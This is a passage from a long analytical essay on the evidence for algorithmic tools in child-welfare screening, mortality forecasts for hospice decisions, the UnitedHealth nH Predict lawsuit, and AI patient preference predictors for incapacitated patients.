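In Northampton, access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. Later maltreatment reports fell, and Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo found no evidence that racial disparities widened. The fall in reports is encouraging, but some of it may come from the extra placements, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbor or teacher might report.

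Northampton's supervisors therefore acted on high scores, while Colorado's teams seem to have used theirs as a prompt to look more closely at everything else. In Colorado, injuries fell but later reports barely changed, so a county that judged the tool by later reports might have concluded that it did nothing.

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found a smaller effect. Because of a technical quirk, staff in a large western county could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, and the study compared the two. Across about 130,000 observations, workers who could see the score screened in somewhat fewer low-risk reports, though this effect faded with time. Seeing the score had no effect on higher-risk reports.

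The people who built these tools also have ties to much of the research. Two of the Allegheny study's three authors, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, disclose that they built the tool, still work with the county and have interests in a data consulting company. Vaithianathan's research center, not Grimon and Mills, built the Colorado tool. The center also supplied the scores and the record of which families were in which group. The trial is part of a research program that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead. The same center won the contract for Northampton's tool, according to The Valley Ledger's *Centre for Social Data Analytics to develop a Decision Aid Tool*. Baron lists a separate project with Putnam-Hornstein among his papers.

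None of this makes the results wrong. Grimon and Mills registered their trial in advance and took their outcome data from hospitals. But the three main studies all test tools from one group of designers, so a county that buys a different product can't assume it will work as well.

### Could the score have decided alone?

These studies compare people who decide with a score to people who decide without one. To test delegation, researchers would need a further group of families for whom the score alone determined who was investigated. Grimon and Mills could not include one because Colorado law ties the decision to the current allegation, which the model does not use. The county must investigate when a caller clearly describes sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a score of 1, and it should not investigate a report that does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, even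 if the child scores 20.

They estimated the result instead, using the families whose scores the software had hidden. They ranked the children by score and supposed that the county investigated the top 30 percent, which is about the share that staff investigated. They then had to work out how each child would have fared:

| | The score would investigate | The score would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
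| Staff investigated | Use what actually happened | Assume the child would have been no worse off without the investigation |
| Staff did not investigate | Assume an investigation would have reduced harm by a fixed amount | Use what actually happened |

Some children were not investigated but would have been if decisions had followed the score. To estimate the harm each of them would have suffered if investigated, Grimon and Mills took the harm the child actually suffered and subtracted the amount by which an investigation reduces harm. Nobody knows how large that reduction is, so they tried a range of values. They did not let the estimate fall below the lowest possible harm, which is no relevant hospital visits.

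The assumption in the top right of the table favors the software because it implies that staff achieved nothing by investigating low-scoring children. Those children could include one with no history and a new allegation of sexual abuse. Using the same *R* for every child is also unrealistic, since an investigation may rescue one child and do nothing for another, but this could favor either the software or the staff.

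Even on these terms, the children whose teams saw a score did slightly better than the estimate for the score alone, provided that an investigation reduces harm by less than one standard deviation. That limit is generous, because the gap in harm between children who entered foster care and those who did not was only about half a standard deviation. But the advantage is too small to distinguish from chance. Grimon and Mills write in their abstract that people and algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation", which is a stronger claim than this result supports. There is no evidence here that removing the workers would have helped, and it remains unclear whether it would have hurt.

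They also considered partial delegation, in which the county must investigate every child above a certain score. Among children who scored 20 but were screened out by staff, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams had no score, and only 0.1 above when they had one. Workers who could see the score had already found most of the children such a rule would catch.

The evidence against using the score alone is clearer on fairness. Relying only on the score would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without it, and Grimon and Mills found no sign that this would have reduced harm to those children more than workers using the score did.

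All of this concerns one deliberately limited model. Unlike this model, many other tools use details of the current report, according to FREOPP, a think tank that favors predictive analytics, and a language model could read the caller's whole account. Grimon and Mills also estimated what would happen if the county knew in advance which children would suffer most. Choosing cases with that knowledge would work better than having workers use a score, if investigations do enough good. No such forecaster exists, but the calculation shows there is room for improvement. Their comparison is a reason not to base decisions on this score alone, but it is weak evidence about a system that can interpret the allegation.

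In an early trial run, Northampton used a score to make one small decision, which was whether a supervisor had to check a screener's choice not to investigate a family. Supervisors had to approve every report that a screener wanted to drop, but if the software returned a score between 1 and 8, the county dropped the report without requiring them to read the file, according to LehighValleyNews.com's *New AI tool helps Northampton Co*.

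### Does the score measure danger or the agency's habits?

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the model predicts whether the child will be removed from home. Removal differs from harm because agencies can miss abuse or remove children who would have been safe at home. If caseworkers and judges are too quick to remove children from poor families, the model will learn to give poor families high scores, and it will look accurate as long as those removals continue.

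The county defends removal as the better of the targets it has tried. The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that target because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect, according to its research review, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). A teacher can report a family on a suspicion, but removing a child requires a court order.

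The Colorado hospital records are stronger evidence that the scores reflect harm to children as well as what agencies tend to do. Even among families whose scores stayed hidden, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. Grimon and Mills found this across the racial, sex and income groups they examined. The scores could still be too high for some families relative to the danger their children face.

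Poor families are the most obvious candidates. Virginia Eubanks argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that Allegheny's model has far more data on families who rely on public services than on families who can pay for private ones. Two mothers may have the same illness and treat their children the same way, but the county will have a counseling record only for the one who uses a county program instead of paying a private therapist.

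In their 2023 audit of the tool, *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group objected to inputs that record whether a person has ever been in jail or used certain public services, because a parent can do nothing to remove them. They also argued that apparently technical decisions, such as labeling a whole household by its highest score, are policy choices. A family with four children has four chances of a high score, and reports about Black children in Allegheny tend to involve more children, so using the highest score can affect Black families disproportionately. They were also concerned that the model could count disability against parents through records of behavioral health services. The Associated Press reported similar concerns, and the U.S. Department of Justice investigated the tool.

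The county has answered that parents with disabilities may also need more support, and that the score only helps staff decide whether to look into a report. An investigation can lead to help, but a parent is unlikely to see an unexpected visit as support when it comes from the agency that can ask a court to take her child. The county's better argument is that screeners could already look up the same records, and used them inconsistently. The tool counts a mother's old jail stay the same way every time, which is fairer only if the model gives it the right weight. The Associated Press found that families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores, so they can't easily challenge that weight.

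So far, the evidence supports the worry about poverty more than the worry about race. In Allegheny, the gap between Black and white families narrowed. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) covers more than a million investigations in 121 counties, where agencies used such tools at a later stage, after screening in a report. Adopting a tool led to fewer confirmed findings of maltreatment among Black and Hispanic children, but more among children at high risk and children from poor families. Some of those additional findings may have been correct, but the pattern is what one would expect from Eubanks's argument, and it resembles what Grimon and Mills estimated for a score acting alone.

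Oregon dropped its tool in 2022 after critics raised concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families. California had already abandoned plans for one, partly for the same reason. Neither decision shows that a tool had harmed anyone. Oregon switched to Structured Decision Making, a common checklist that adds and subtracts points according to a worker's answers. Haim and Vaithianathan note that agencies typically use the checklist's weights without testing them on local data. Vaithianathan builds a competing product, but the point is fair, since a state that replaces one score with another needs evidence about both. Child Welfare Monitor raises the opposite concern in *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), where it asks whether pressure to avoid reinforcing racial disparities will make these tools less effective.

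### High risk does not mean that intervention will help

Suppose the county has time to investigate only one of two reports. Mia has a 40 percent chance of serious harm over the next two years. Caseworkers have already visited three times, and another visit would lower her risk to 38 percent. Danny's risk is 20 percent, but a caseworker who got Tess back into treatment this week could lower it to 10 percent. Mia is in more danger, but a visit could reduce Danny's risk by five times as much. A score that ranks children by risk does not estimate how much a visit would lower that risk.

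This may explain why Colorado's workers did better without investigating more high-scoring children. Thirty percent of the children with the highest score had been investigated in the previous year. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers were considering whether another investigation would make a difference, which the model could not estimate.

The same problem is more serious for removal, because researchers disagree about whether foster care helps the children for whom the decision is close. Children in foster care were usually in worse situations to begin with than children at home, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Researchers instead rely on the near-random assignment of investigators, as in the Michigan research on racial disparities. Some children enter care only because they were assigned a strict investigator, and comparing children assigned to strict and lenient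 investigators shows how foster care affected this group.

In *Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (2007), Joseph Doyle used this method in Illinois and found that school-age children in close cases tended to do better if they stayed at home, with less delinquency, fewer teenage births and higher earnings, though his estimates were imprecise. By contrast, Gross and Baron's *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (2021) used it in Michigan and found that foster care made children safer and improved their results at school. The gains appeared after the children had left care, when most had gone back to their parents, so Gross and Baron think improvements the parents made in the meantime were an important reason.

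Both findings could be right, because they come from different states and periods and measure different things. Foster care in Illinois also tended to last much longer, whereas a short stay that gives a parent time to recover may help a child. If that explains the difference, the effect of removing Danny depends on how quickly Tess can get treatment and how soon he can go home, and his score includes neither.

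A model could in principle estimate benefit instead of risk. Its designers would need to know how similar children fared with and without an investigation or a placement, and agencies rarely make those decisions randomly enough to provide that data. Until they do, a high score is a reason to look at a family more closely, but not to take the child. A drop in later reports can't show whether Northampton's extra placements helped the children at highest risk, as foster care did in Michigan, or harmed them, as it seems to have done in Illinois.

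## Can a prediction of death settle when hospice should begin?

Death is easier to define and record than danger to a child, and a better forecast of it could help doctors discuss hospice with patients earlier. But a patient who will probably die within six months doesn't have to choose hospice, so even a perfect forecast would show only who might qualify.

### How the models estimate survival

A mortality model predicts a patient's risk of dying within a chosen period. It learns from past records which combinations of age, diagnoses, test results and other entries preceded a death. The review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (2026) calls this the most studied use of machine learning in palliative care, with forecasts that look ahead from 30 days to 15 months. Palliative care treats symptoms and distress, and unlike hospice it can run alongside treatment for the disease.

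Language models can now attempt the same forecast without being trained for it. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, a short paragraph about each of about 23,000 cancer patients, with facts such as age, stage and where the cancer had spread. They asked it for the chance that the patient would be alive at each half-year mark over the next ten years. The facts came from two sets of hospital records, and in one set another language model had first extracted them from clinicians' notes. They compared GPT-5.6-Sol with a random survival forest, a conventional model that averages many decision trees, which was trained separately for each type of cancer.

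Accuracy here means the average gap between predicted and actual survival. For lung cancer in one set of records, the language model was off by 2.35 years and the forest by 2.16. For prostate cancer, the language model did slightly better, with an error of 5.5 years compared with the forest's 6.6. Many patients were still alive when the records ended, so the researchers had to estimate when they would die.

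Ranking patients by risk is a separate skill, measured by how often a model assigns the higher risk to whichever of two patients dies first. The language model was worse at this than the forest for all five cancers in both sets of records, including prostate cancer, where it scored 0.75 against the forest's 0.82 (0.5 is guessing).

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that about 30 of every 100 patients given a 30 percent chance of dying do die. A model could rank patients perfectly by risk and still estimate twice the true risk for each one. That would not matter to a doctor deciding whom to see first, but it would make a rule based on a six-month prognosis unreliable. According to the paper's results section, the language model was poorly calibrated in all ten combinations of cancer type and set of hospital records, although the discussion lists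 two as exceptions. The forest was well calibrated in one set of records and mostly not in the other.

The study's errors, measured in years, are a poor guide to how the models would perform on patients close to hospice, because many of its patients had years to live and both models made their smallest errors over short periods. The study offers better evidence about consistency. When the researchers ran the same descriptions three times, a patient's predicted survival typically varied by 0.23 years, or nearly three months. That is small in a ten-year forecast, but it could move a very sick patient across the six-month line. Unlike Joan, the patients had cancer, as in most of the research on doctors' forecasts.

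### What each mistake costs

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will die within six months. A model correctly flags 60 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900.

| | Die within six months | Live longer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Most flagged patients outlive the forecast because far more patients were going to live than die. The model classifies 870 of the 1,000 patients correctly, or 87 percent. A model that flagged nobody would classify 900 correctly, so a vendor's overall accuracy figure is almost no help in judging whether the tool is useful.

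The 40 missed patients may go on with chemotherapy or hospital stays they would have refused if they had known their prognosis, and may enter hospice only in their last week or not at all. The effect on the 90 depends on how the clinic uses the flag. If it prompts a doctor to ask what matters to the patient, a wrong flag leads to an awkward and perhaps frightening half hour. If it decides enrollment, a patient with years to live loses Medicare coverage for treating the illness until someone notices the mistake or she leaves hospice.

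The clinic can trade one mistake for the other by moving the cutoff, and where to set it depends on the benefit and harm of acting. Let *p* be the patient's chance of dying within six months, *B* the benefit of acting if she will die in that time, and *C* the harm of acting if she won't. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. A cutoff of 10 percent therefore makes sense only if the benefit is at least nine times the harm. That is plausible for a conversation but much less plausible for giving up treatment. If the benefit and harm of giving up treatment were equal, the cutoff would be 50 percent. The model estimates only *p*, so someone else has to judge *B* and *C*, which differ from patient to patient.

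### What happened when doctors saw the forecasts

The best evidence comes from *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020), a study in which cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania used a 10 percent cutoff to prompt conversations. The nine clinics, in eight groups, all began with usual care. Every four weeks, two more groups, in random order, started receiving the forecasts, until all eight had them. The researchers could then compare clinics with and without the forecasts in the same month, and each clinic before and after it received them.

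Every Thursday the model estimated the six-month risk of death for each patient with an appointment the following week. Doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants got a list of up to six of their highest-risk patients and an email showing how their record of conversations with patients compared with their colleagues'. Unless they had opted out, they also got a text message on the morning of each listed appointment. The conversations followed a guide that covers what the patient understands about the illness, what she hopes for and which treatments she would want.

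Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed 20,506 patients over 40 weeks.

| | Usual care | Forecasts and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients' visits with a recorded conversation | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Other patients' visits with a recorded conversation | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Chemotherapy or immunotherapy in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
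| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Entered hospice before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| Average hospice stay | 24 days | 26 days |

Conversations roughly quadrupled for flagged patients, and fewer patients received cancer drugs in their last two weeks of life. After adjusting for clinic and period, the researchers estimated that the odds of this late treatment fell by three quarters. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate is far larger than the raw percentages suggest and only 24 patients in the usual-care group had late treatment. Neither hospice use nor the length of hospice stays changed. The trial did not measure whether patients felt better or got the care they wanted.

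The study also cannot separate the effect of the forecast from that of the emails and texts. Conversations tripled for patients the model had not flagged too, which suggests that the reminders changed doctors' habits generally. A later Penn trial, described in *Using the Translational Science Benefits Model to assess the impact*, found that sending additional messages to both patients and clinicians led to more recorded conversations than flags and text reminders alone.

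The model's errors were close to those of the invented clinic. Of the 2,261 patients it flagged as high-risk, 35 percent had died by the end of follow-up, compared with 3.4 percent of the rest. It had flagged 56 percent of everyone who died. The comparison is rough because not all of the deaths came within six months of a flag, but most of the flagged patients were still alive when follow-up ended.

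Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) give some reason to doubt that a forecast without reminders would have done as much. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, they showed 51 oncologists three invented lung cancer patients, first without and then with a forecast from a supposed algorithm. The share of estimates within a third of the benchmark rose from 55 to about 76 percent. But the forecasts came from the same benchmark the researchers used to score the estimates, so part of that gain shows only that the oncologists moved toward the number they were shown. The oncologists recommended palliative care and advance care planning about as often as before, perhaps because they already favored both for patients this ill.

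A trial in Tennessee went further by making palliative care referral the default. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) randomized 15 clinics treating 562 people with advanced lung or digestive cancers. Their algorithm scored patients on risk factors from palliative care guidelines, so it estimated need instead of predicting death, and a staff member checked each score against the chart. In about half the clinics, the oncologist then had 48 hours to cancel the referral and give a reason. Otherwise, a nurse phoned the patient to offer a visit.

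Forty-four percent of patients in those clinics saw a palliative care specialist within 12 weeks, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. Among patients who died, 6.5 percent had cancer treatment in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1 percent elsewhere, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Quality of life was no better, although only 78 patients answered the final survey. The share who entered hospice in their last three days wasn't significantly lower.

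The default worked partly because doctors rarely canceled, letting about 90 percent of referrals go ahead. Patients opted out more often. Of the 265 whose doctors left the referral in place, 166 agreed to a visit. The other 99 evidently wanted a choice, even about care that didn't require them to give up anything else, and enrolling patients automatically based on the output would have taken that choice away.

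### What the forecast leaves open

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives Joan a 60 percent chance of dying within six months, and both daughters believe it. Carol takes it as a reason to stop the hospital trips. Denise sees a 40 percent chance that her mother will live longer, and wants her to have that time. They disagree about how much discomfort Joan would accept for more time and how good her days are now, so more data about survival wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

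The family's own limits matter too. Hospice staff visit but usually don't stay, so Denise would have to turn her mother in bed, give morphine during the night and decide whether to call about a change in breathing. If she has a job or a bad back, hospice at home may fail even if the forecast is right, and a nursing home may be the better plan. A medical record may list Denise as next of kin without mentioning any of this. A language model, unlike a conventional mortality model, could get these details from her in conversation, but the plan would then depend on her answers as well as the forecast.

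None of this justifies withholding the prediction. Without it, Carol and Denise might spend a month arguing about whether their mother is dying and never discuss what she would want.

### When a forecast makes itself true

A model bases its forecast on what happened to earlier patients under the care they received. If doctors change a new patient's care because of the forecast, they can also change whether it comes true.

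If the clinic enrolled all 150 flagged patients in hospice, 60 would die within six months, as they would have anyway. Another 15 might get an infection that a hospital would have cured, and die of it at home in the same six months. With 75 deaths, the share of correct flags would rise from 40 to 50 percent, and the model would appear to have improved because 15 more people died. If its designers retrained it on these records, it would give similar patients an even higher risk of death.

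Whether those 15 deaths are a harm depends on what the patients chose. A patient who knew the odds and preferred to stay home may have had the death she wanted, but one who gave up antibiotics because a doctor told her she was dying anyway lost years of life because of a wrong prediction. The model's accuracy figures would be the same in both cases. The title of a 2025 paper by van Amsterdam and colleagues describes this danger: *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

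Withdrawing life support is the extreme case, since a patient who depends on a ventilator usually dies soon after the team removes it. If the team withdraws support from patients with a predicted 95 percent chance of death, almost all of them will die, and the hospital won't find out if only 70 percent would have died with continued treatment. A doctor's pessimistic prediction can also lead to the death it predicts. But one doctor affects only her own patients, and a colleague may disagree with her, while a hospital's model repeats its mistake for every patient with a similar record.

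Researchers can look for the effect by hiding a model's predictions from doctors for some patients and comparing survival. The Penn model ran this way during the usual-care periods, so a hospital can do this without much trouble. In Tennessee, 31 percent of patients in the referral clinics and 33 percent in the others died within 24 weeks, so there is no sign that offering palliative care hastened death, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. The trial is also weak evidence about delegating the decision to a model, because doctors and patients could both refuse the referral.

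### Whose purpose does the forecast serve?

A hospital short of beds, a hospice paid by the day and a daughter who wants more time could each use the same forecast of Joan's survival for a different purpose. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest seller of private Medicare plans, involves a similar conflict, though over rehabilitation after a hospital stay rather than hospice. The software in that case, nH Predict, forecasts length of care instead of death. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, says it compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care she should need. A nurse could use that estimate to plan a discharge, and an insurer could use it to decide when to stop paying.

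The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth did the second. Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that the complaint also accuses the company of disciplining or firing employees who departed from the software's projections. If so, a person may have signed each denial without being free to decide otherwise.

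UnitedHealth Group denies this. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits that it did not cover Lokken's care after the denial, but rejects nearly all the allegations about how it reached such decisions. It has told the court that the claim that nH Predict makes coverage decisions is a "faulty premise".

According to the complaint, about 90 percent of challenged denials were reversed, but only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals and about two reversals. Social media posts often say the software has a "90 percent error rate", but people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so nobody can infer from these figures how many of the other 998 denials were wrong. The figures do suggest that an appeals process can leave most errors undiscovered.

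No court has decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgment, and the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) expressly leaves that question for later. Judge John Tunheim had dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth because federal law overrides them, but let claims for breach of contract and bad faith go ahead. The order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed the software to replace doctors, how much it expected to save and how it rewarded staff, but not the source code or data. It also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the subsidiary behind the software. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the software caused the rise or that the extra denials were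 wrong.

*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients. Under that schedule, the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. The surviving claims rest on the plan's documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A jury could therefore find that UnitedHealth broke that promise without deciding whether the forecasts were accurate.

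## Can AI say what a patient who cannot speak would want?

Even with a perfect forecast of Joan's survival, her daughters would still have to guess whether she would accept a ventilator. Some bioethicists want to build a patient preference predictor, software that would estimate which treatment a patient would choose if she still had the capacity to choose. Surrogates try to work out the same thing under substituted judgment. Relatives get it right only about two thirds of the time, so a predictor wouldn't have to be very accurate to match them. Many relatives also feel distress for months afterwards.

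### From survey answers to a patient's own words

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a version based on surveys. Researchers would ask large numbers of people which treatments they would want if they became too ill to decide, and record demographic details such as age. When a patient lost capacity, the software would estimate her wishes from the answers of people like her. Suppose 720 of 1,000 widows in their eighties said they would refuse a ventilator if they had advanced dementia. The software would estimate a 72 percent chance that Joan would refuse it too.

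That estimate doesn't draw on anything Joan thought or said. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a personalized version, called the P4, to address this. The P4 would be a language model that has been fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller set of texts until its output resembles them. For Joan, these could be her emails, messages and medical records, or answers she had given to questions about treatment. A doctor would then describe her condition and ask the model what she would choose.

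The designers also have to decide what the model should predict. The philosopher Schwan pointed out that the choice a person would make can differ from the choice that best fits her values. If Joan had always been terrified of needles, a model of her actual choices might predict that she would refuse an intravenous drug, even if she would have been glad afterwards that she was given it. Earp and colleagues agree, in their 2026 reply to critics, that the P4 should follow her deeper values in such a case. But this makes the P4 harder to test, because researchers can ask people what they would choose and compare the answers with its predictions, but they have no such record of what a person's values required.

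### How accurate are the predictors so far?

Two critics of the P4, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, helped build the first predictor based on machine learning. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on aging. They trained three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information a hospital would probably have on record, and the third used richer information about personal preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest. Accuracy reached 70.6 percent, and all three models did better than the participants' partners.

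As with forecasts of death, part of such a score can come from predicting the more common answer for everyone. The comparison with partners is more informative because the partners predicted the same people's answers.

Language models have shown similar accuracy. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices* reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, correctly predicted people's choices between hypothetical treatments about 70 percent of the time. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53 percent with five sample questions to 64 percent with ten, then leveled off. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, adds that the earlier results of around 70 percent came from data in which people's preferences were much alike. It is harder to predict the choices of patients with unusual preferences, who are the ones a personalized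 tool is supposed to help.

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tried something closer to appointing an AI system as a surrogate. They asked 15 people in Singapore, all aged 40 or over, to train one. Participants listed the activities they valued and their goals for care, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of an illness, and decided in each whether they would want resuscitation. They saw what the system, which ran on GPT-4o, had chosen for them only after deciding. Their comments went into its instructions for the next round.

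Participants said they agreed with the system in 65 of 75 decisions, or 87 percent. In nine of those 65, however, the system had contradicted the choice they had just made, and they came round to its view. Comparing the system's choices with the participants' first choices gives a lower figure:

| | System chose resuscitation | System chose no resuscitation |
|---|---|---|
| Person wanted resuscitation | 26 | 6 |
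| Person refused it | 13 | 30 |

The system matched 56 of 75 choices, or 75 percent. The personal information seems to have helped it very little, because predicting the majority's answer to each scenario for everyone would have matched 53. That rule has an unfair advantage, though, since it uses the participants' own answers to find the majority.

The nine changes of mind could mean that the system's reasoning helped people notice what they cared about, or that it persuaded them to agree with it. An unconscious patient can't change their mind to match the system's view, so the 75 percent figure is the better guide to how well it would do in a hospital.

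All of these tests used imagined illnesses, because real patients who have lost capacity can rarely confirm an answer. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers could ask them what they want shortly before they lose it, ask again if they recover, and compare both answers with a prediction based only on earlier data. That would be a better test, but it would leave out everyone who died or never recovered, including many of the patients for whom the decision mattered most.

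Earp and colleagues are optimistic partly because of a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people and had language models imitate them. The models scored about 85 percent on a social survey, relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues say similar accuracy on medical choices would be much better than most relatives achieve. But if people repeated 80 percent of their answers, a model with that score would match only 68 percent of their answers, about as often as relatives are right.

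### Does a correct guess respect the patient?

If a hospital chose Joan's treatment by tossing a coin and happened to pick what she wanted, few people would say it had respected her wishes. Critics of the survey-based predictor think it has a milder form of this fault, because it bases her treatment on what other widows want. Joan might be one of the 28 percent who would accept the ventilator, and she might have good reasons.

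The personalized version uses Joan's own words, but the philosopher Annoni thinks this isn't enough. Marchegiani (2026) explains his view in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. Autonomy, on this view, includes taking part in the decision, and a preference carries the patient's authority only if she expressed it through an act of self-determination, such as signing an advance directive. When Joan writes in an email that she hates hospitals, she reveals an attitude but doesn't give anyone an instruction. The P4's designers answer that a model trained on her recorded words and behavior is still connected to the values she held, even though she can no longer take part.

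Annoni is right that a prediction isn't consent, and this is a good reason not to give it the force of a signed directive. But his standard would also exclude much of what relatives rely on. When Joan said at her husband's bedside that nobody was to keep her going like that, she was probably grieving, not making a medical decision, yet an ethics committee would still want to hear about it. Annoni's argument is therefore a weak reason to ignore a prediction.

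Starke and Jox object instead that respecting a patient means understanding the reasons behind her preferences, which takes experience of her as a person. Earp and colleagues reply with the example of a grandfather who would refuse treatment in a coma if he had less than a 25 percent chance of recovering his faculties. Knowing this helps his family even if nobody knows why he felt that way. A P4's prediction could also come with a reason, such as an old email about a stroke that left a friend's father unable to communicate, and the family could judge whether the reason was a good one.

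Understanding why a patient holds a preference matters more in situations the patient never considered. If the grandfather's real fear was of being a burden, and his family has since found free full-time care, his old rule may no longer apply, but someone who knows only the rule can't tell.

A model can also imitate a patient who never agreed with what it produces. Marchegiani imagines one that has learned the patient's style and writes "please just let me go" or "I'm scared of dying" to relatives who recognize the voice. A neutral summary would be less distressing, but the patient still wouldn't have approved its content.

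One remedy is to use the model earlier. The bioethicists Ballantyne and Style suggested that a P4 could draft an advance directive while the person can still read, correct and sign it. The decision would then be her own, which would satisfy Annoni. This would need some care, because people may accept a machine's draft even when it contradicts what they said a minute before, as the changes of mind in Singapore show.

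One critic, Mertes, argues that helping people write directives would be simpler and more efficient than building a predictor. *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making*, by German ethicists, also argues that prediction cannot replace advance care planning. Earp and colleagues respond that doctors and officials have promoted directives for decades with limited success. They cite a review by Morrison and colleagues that found no evidence that advance care planning influences end-of-life decisions or makes patients more likely to get the care they want. One problem is that a directive covers only the situations its author foresaw. In Singapore, nine of the 15 participants revised at least one stated preference over the five scenarios in a single workshop.

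### Would it be better to search than to predict?

Marchegiani argues that the P4 fails whatever the patient's records contain. If the records show what she wanted, her family and doctors should read that evidence directly. If they don't, the model will still produce an answer, but will base it on patterns in other people's writing. The personalized version was meant to fix this problem, but it makes the problem harder to notice because the tool is presented as specific to the patient.

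Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash. She might survive on life support, but with brain damage and complete paralysis. A month earlier, Alice told a close friend in a long conversation that she could think of nothing worse than living like that. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but the prediction would leave out that the remark was recent, serious and made to someone she trusted.

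In a harder version, Alice has spent most of her life in a church that regards withdrawing life support as a sin. She recently told a friend that she has doubts, but she still repeats the old view to her family because she fears their judgment. A model trained on everything she wrote would probably reproduce the view she expressed most often. The model's designers could give more weight to private or recent messages, but that wouldn't help if she told her family one thing and her friend another in the same week.

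Marchegiani would build a search tool instead. A clinician would enter the medical question, and the software would find passages in the patient's records that are close to it in meaning, even if they use different words. It would return the passages unaltered, sorted by whether they favor or oppose treatment, with the date, the source and a link to the original. The family and doctors would then decide what the passages meant.

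This is the better design for a patient who left clear statements, but the argument against prediction is less convincing when the records contain many weak clues and no single message that settles the question. Perhaps Joan postponed two operations, chose a risky trip over a safe one and complained whenever a nurse fussed over her. None of these would seem to answer a question about ventilators, but a friend would reasonably infer something from the pattern, and a model might too. Marchegiani concedes that researchers have to test how accurate the P4 is without direct evidence. She adds that it should have to outperform both her search tool and relatives, by enough to justify being harder to check.

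Some of her criticism also applies only to fine-tuning, which mixes a patient's words into the model so that nobody can reliably trace an answer back to a message. A model that instead reads the messages when asked the question could quote them alongside its prediction. The family could then check the quotations, though not the model's inference from them.

Searching can also seriously invade a patient's privacy. Someone looking for Alice's views on paralysis might come across her sexual orientation, an affair or a friend's confidences, and reveal them to the relatives she had hidden them from. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first. A P4 reveals less, and Earp and colleagues note that a hospital could run it on its own computers. Ideally, they would get each patient's permission while the patient still has capacity, and otherwise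 ask a surrogate or use only public posts. Public posts would probably be the worst evidence, because people use them to present themselves as they want to be seen.

### What happens to the family

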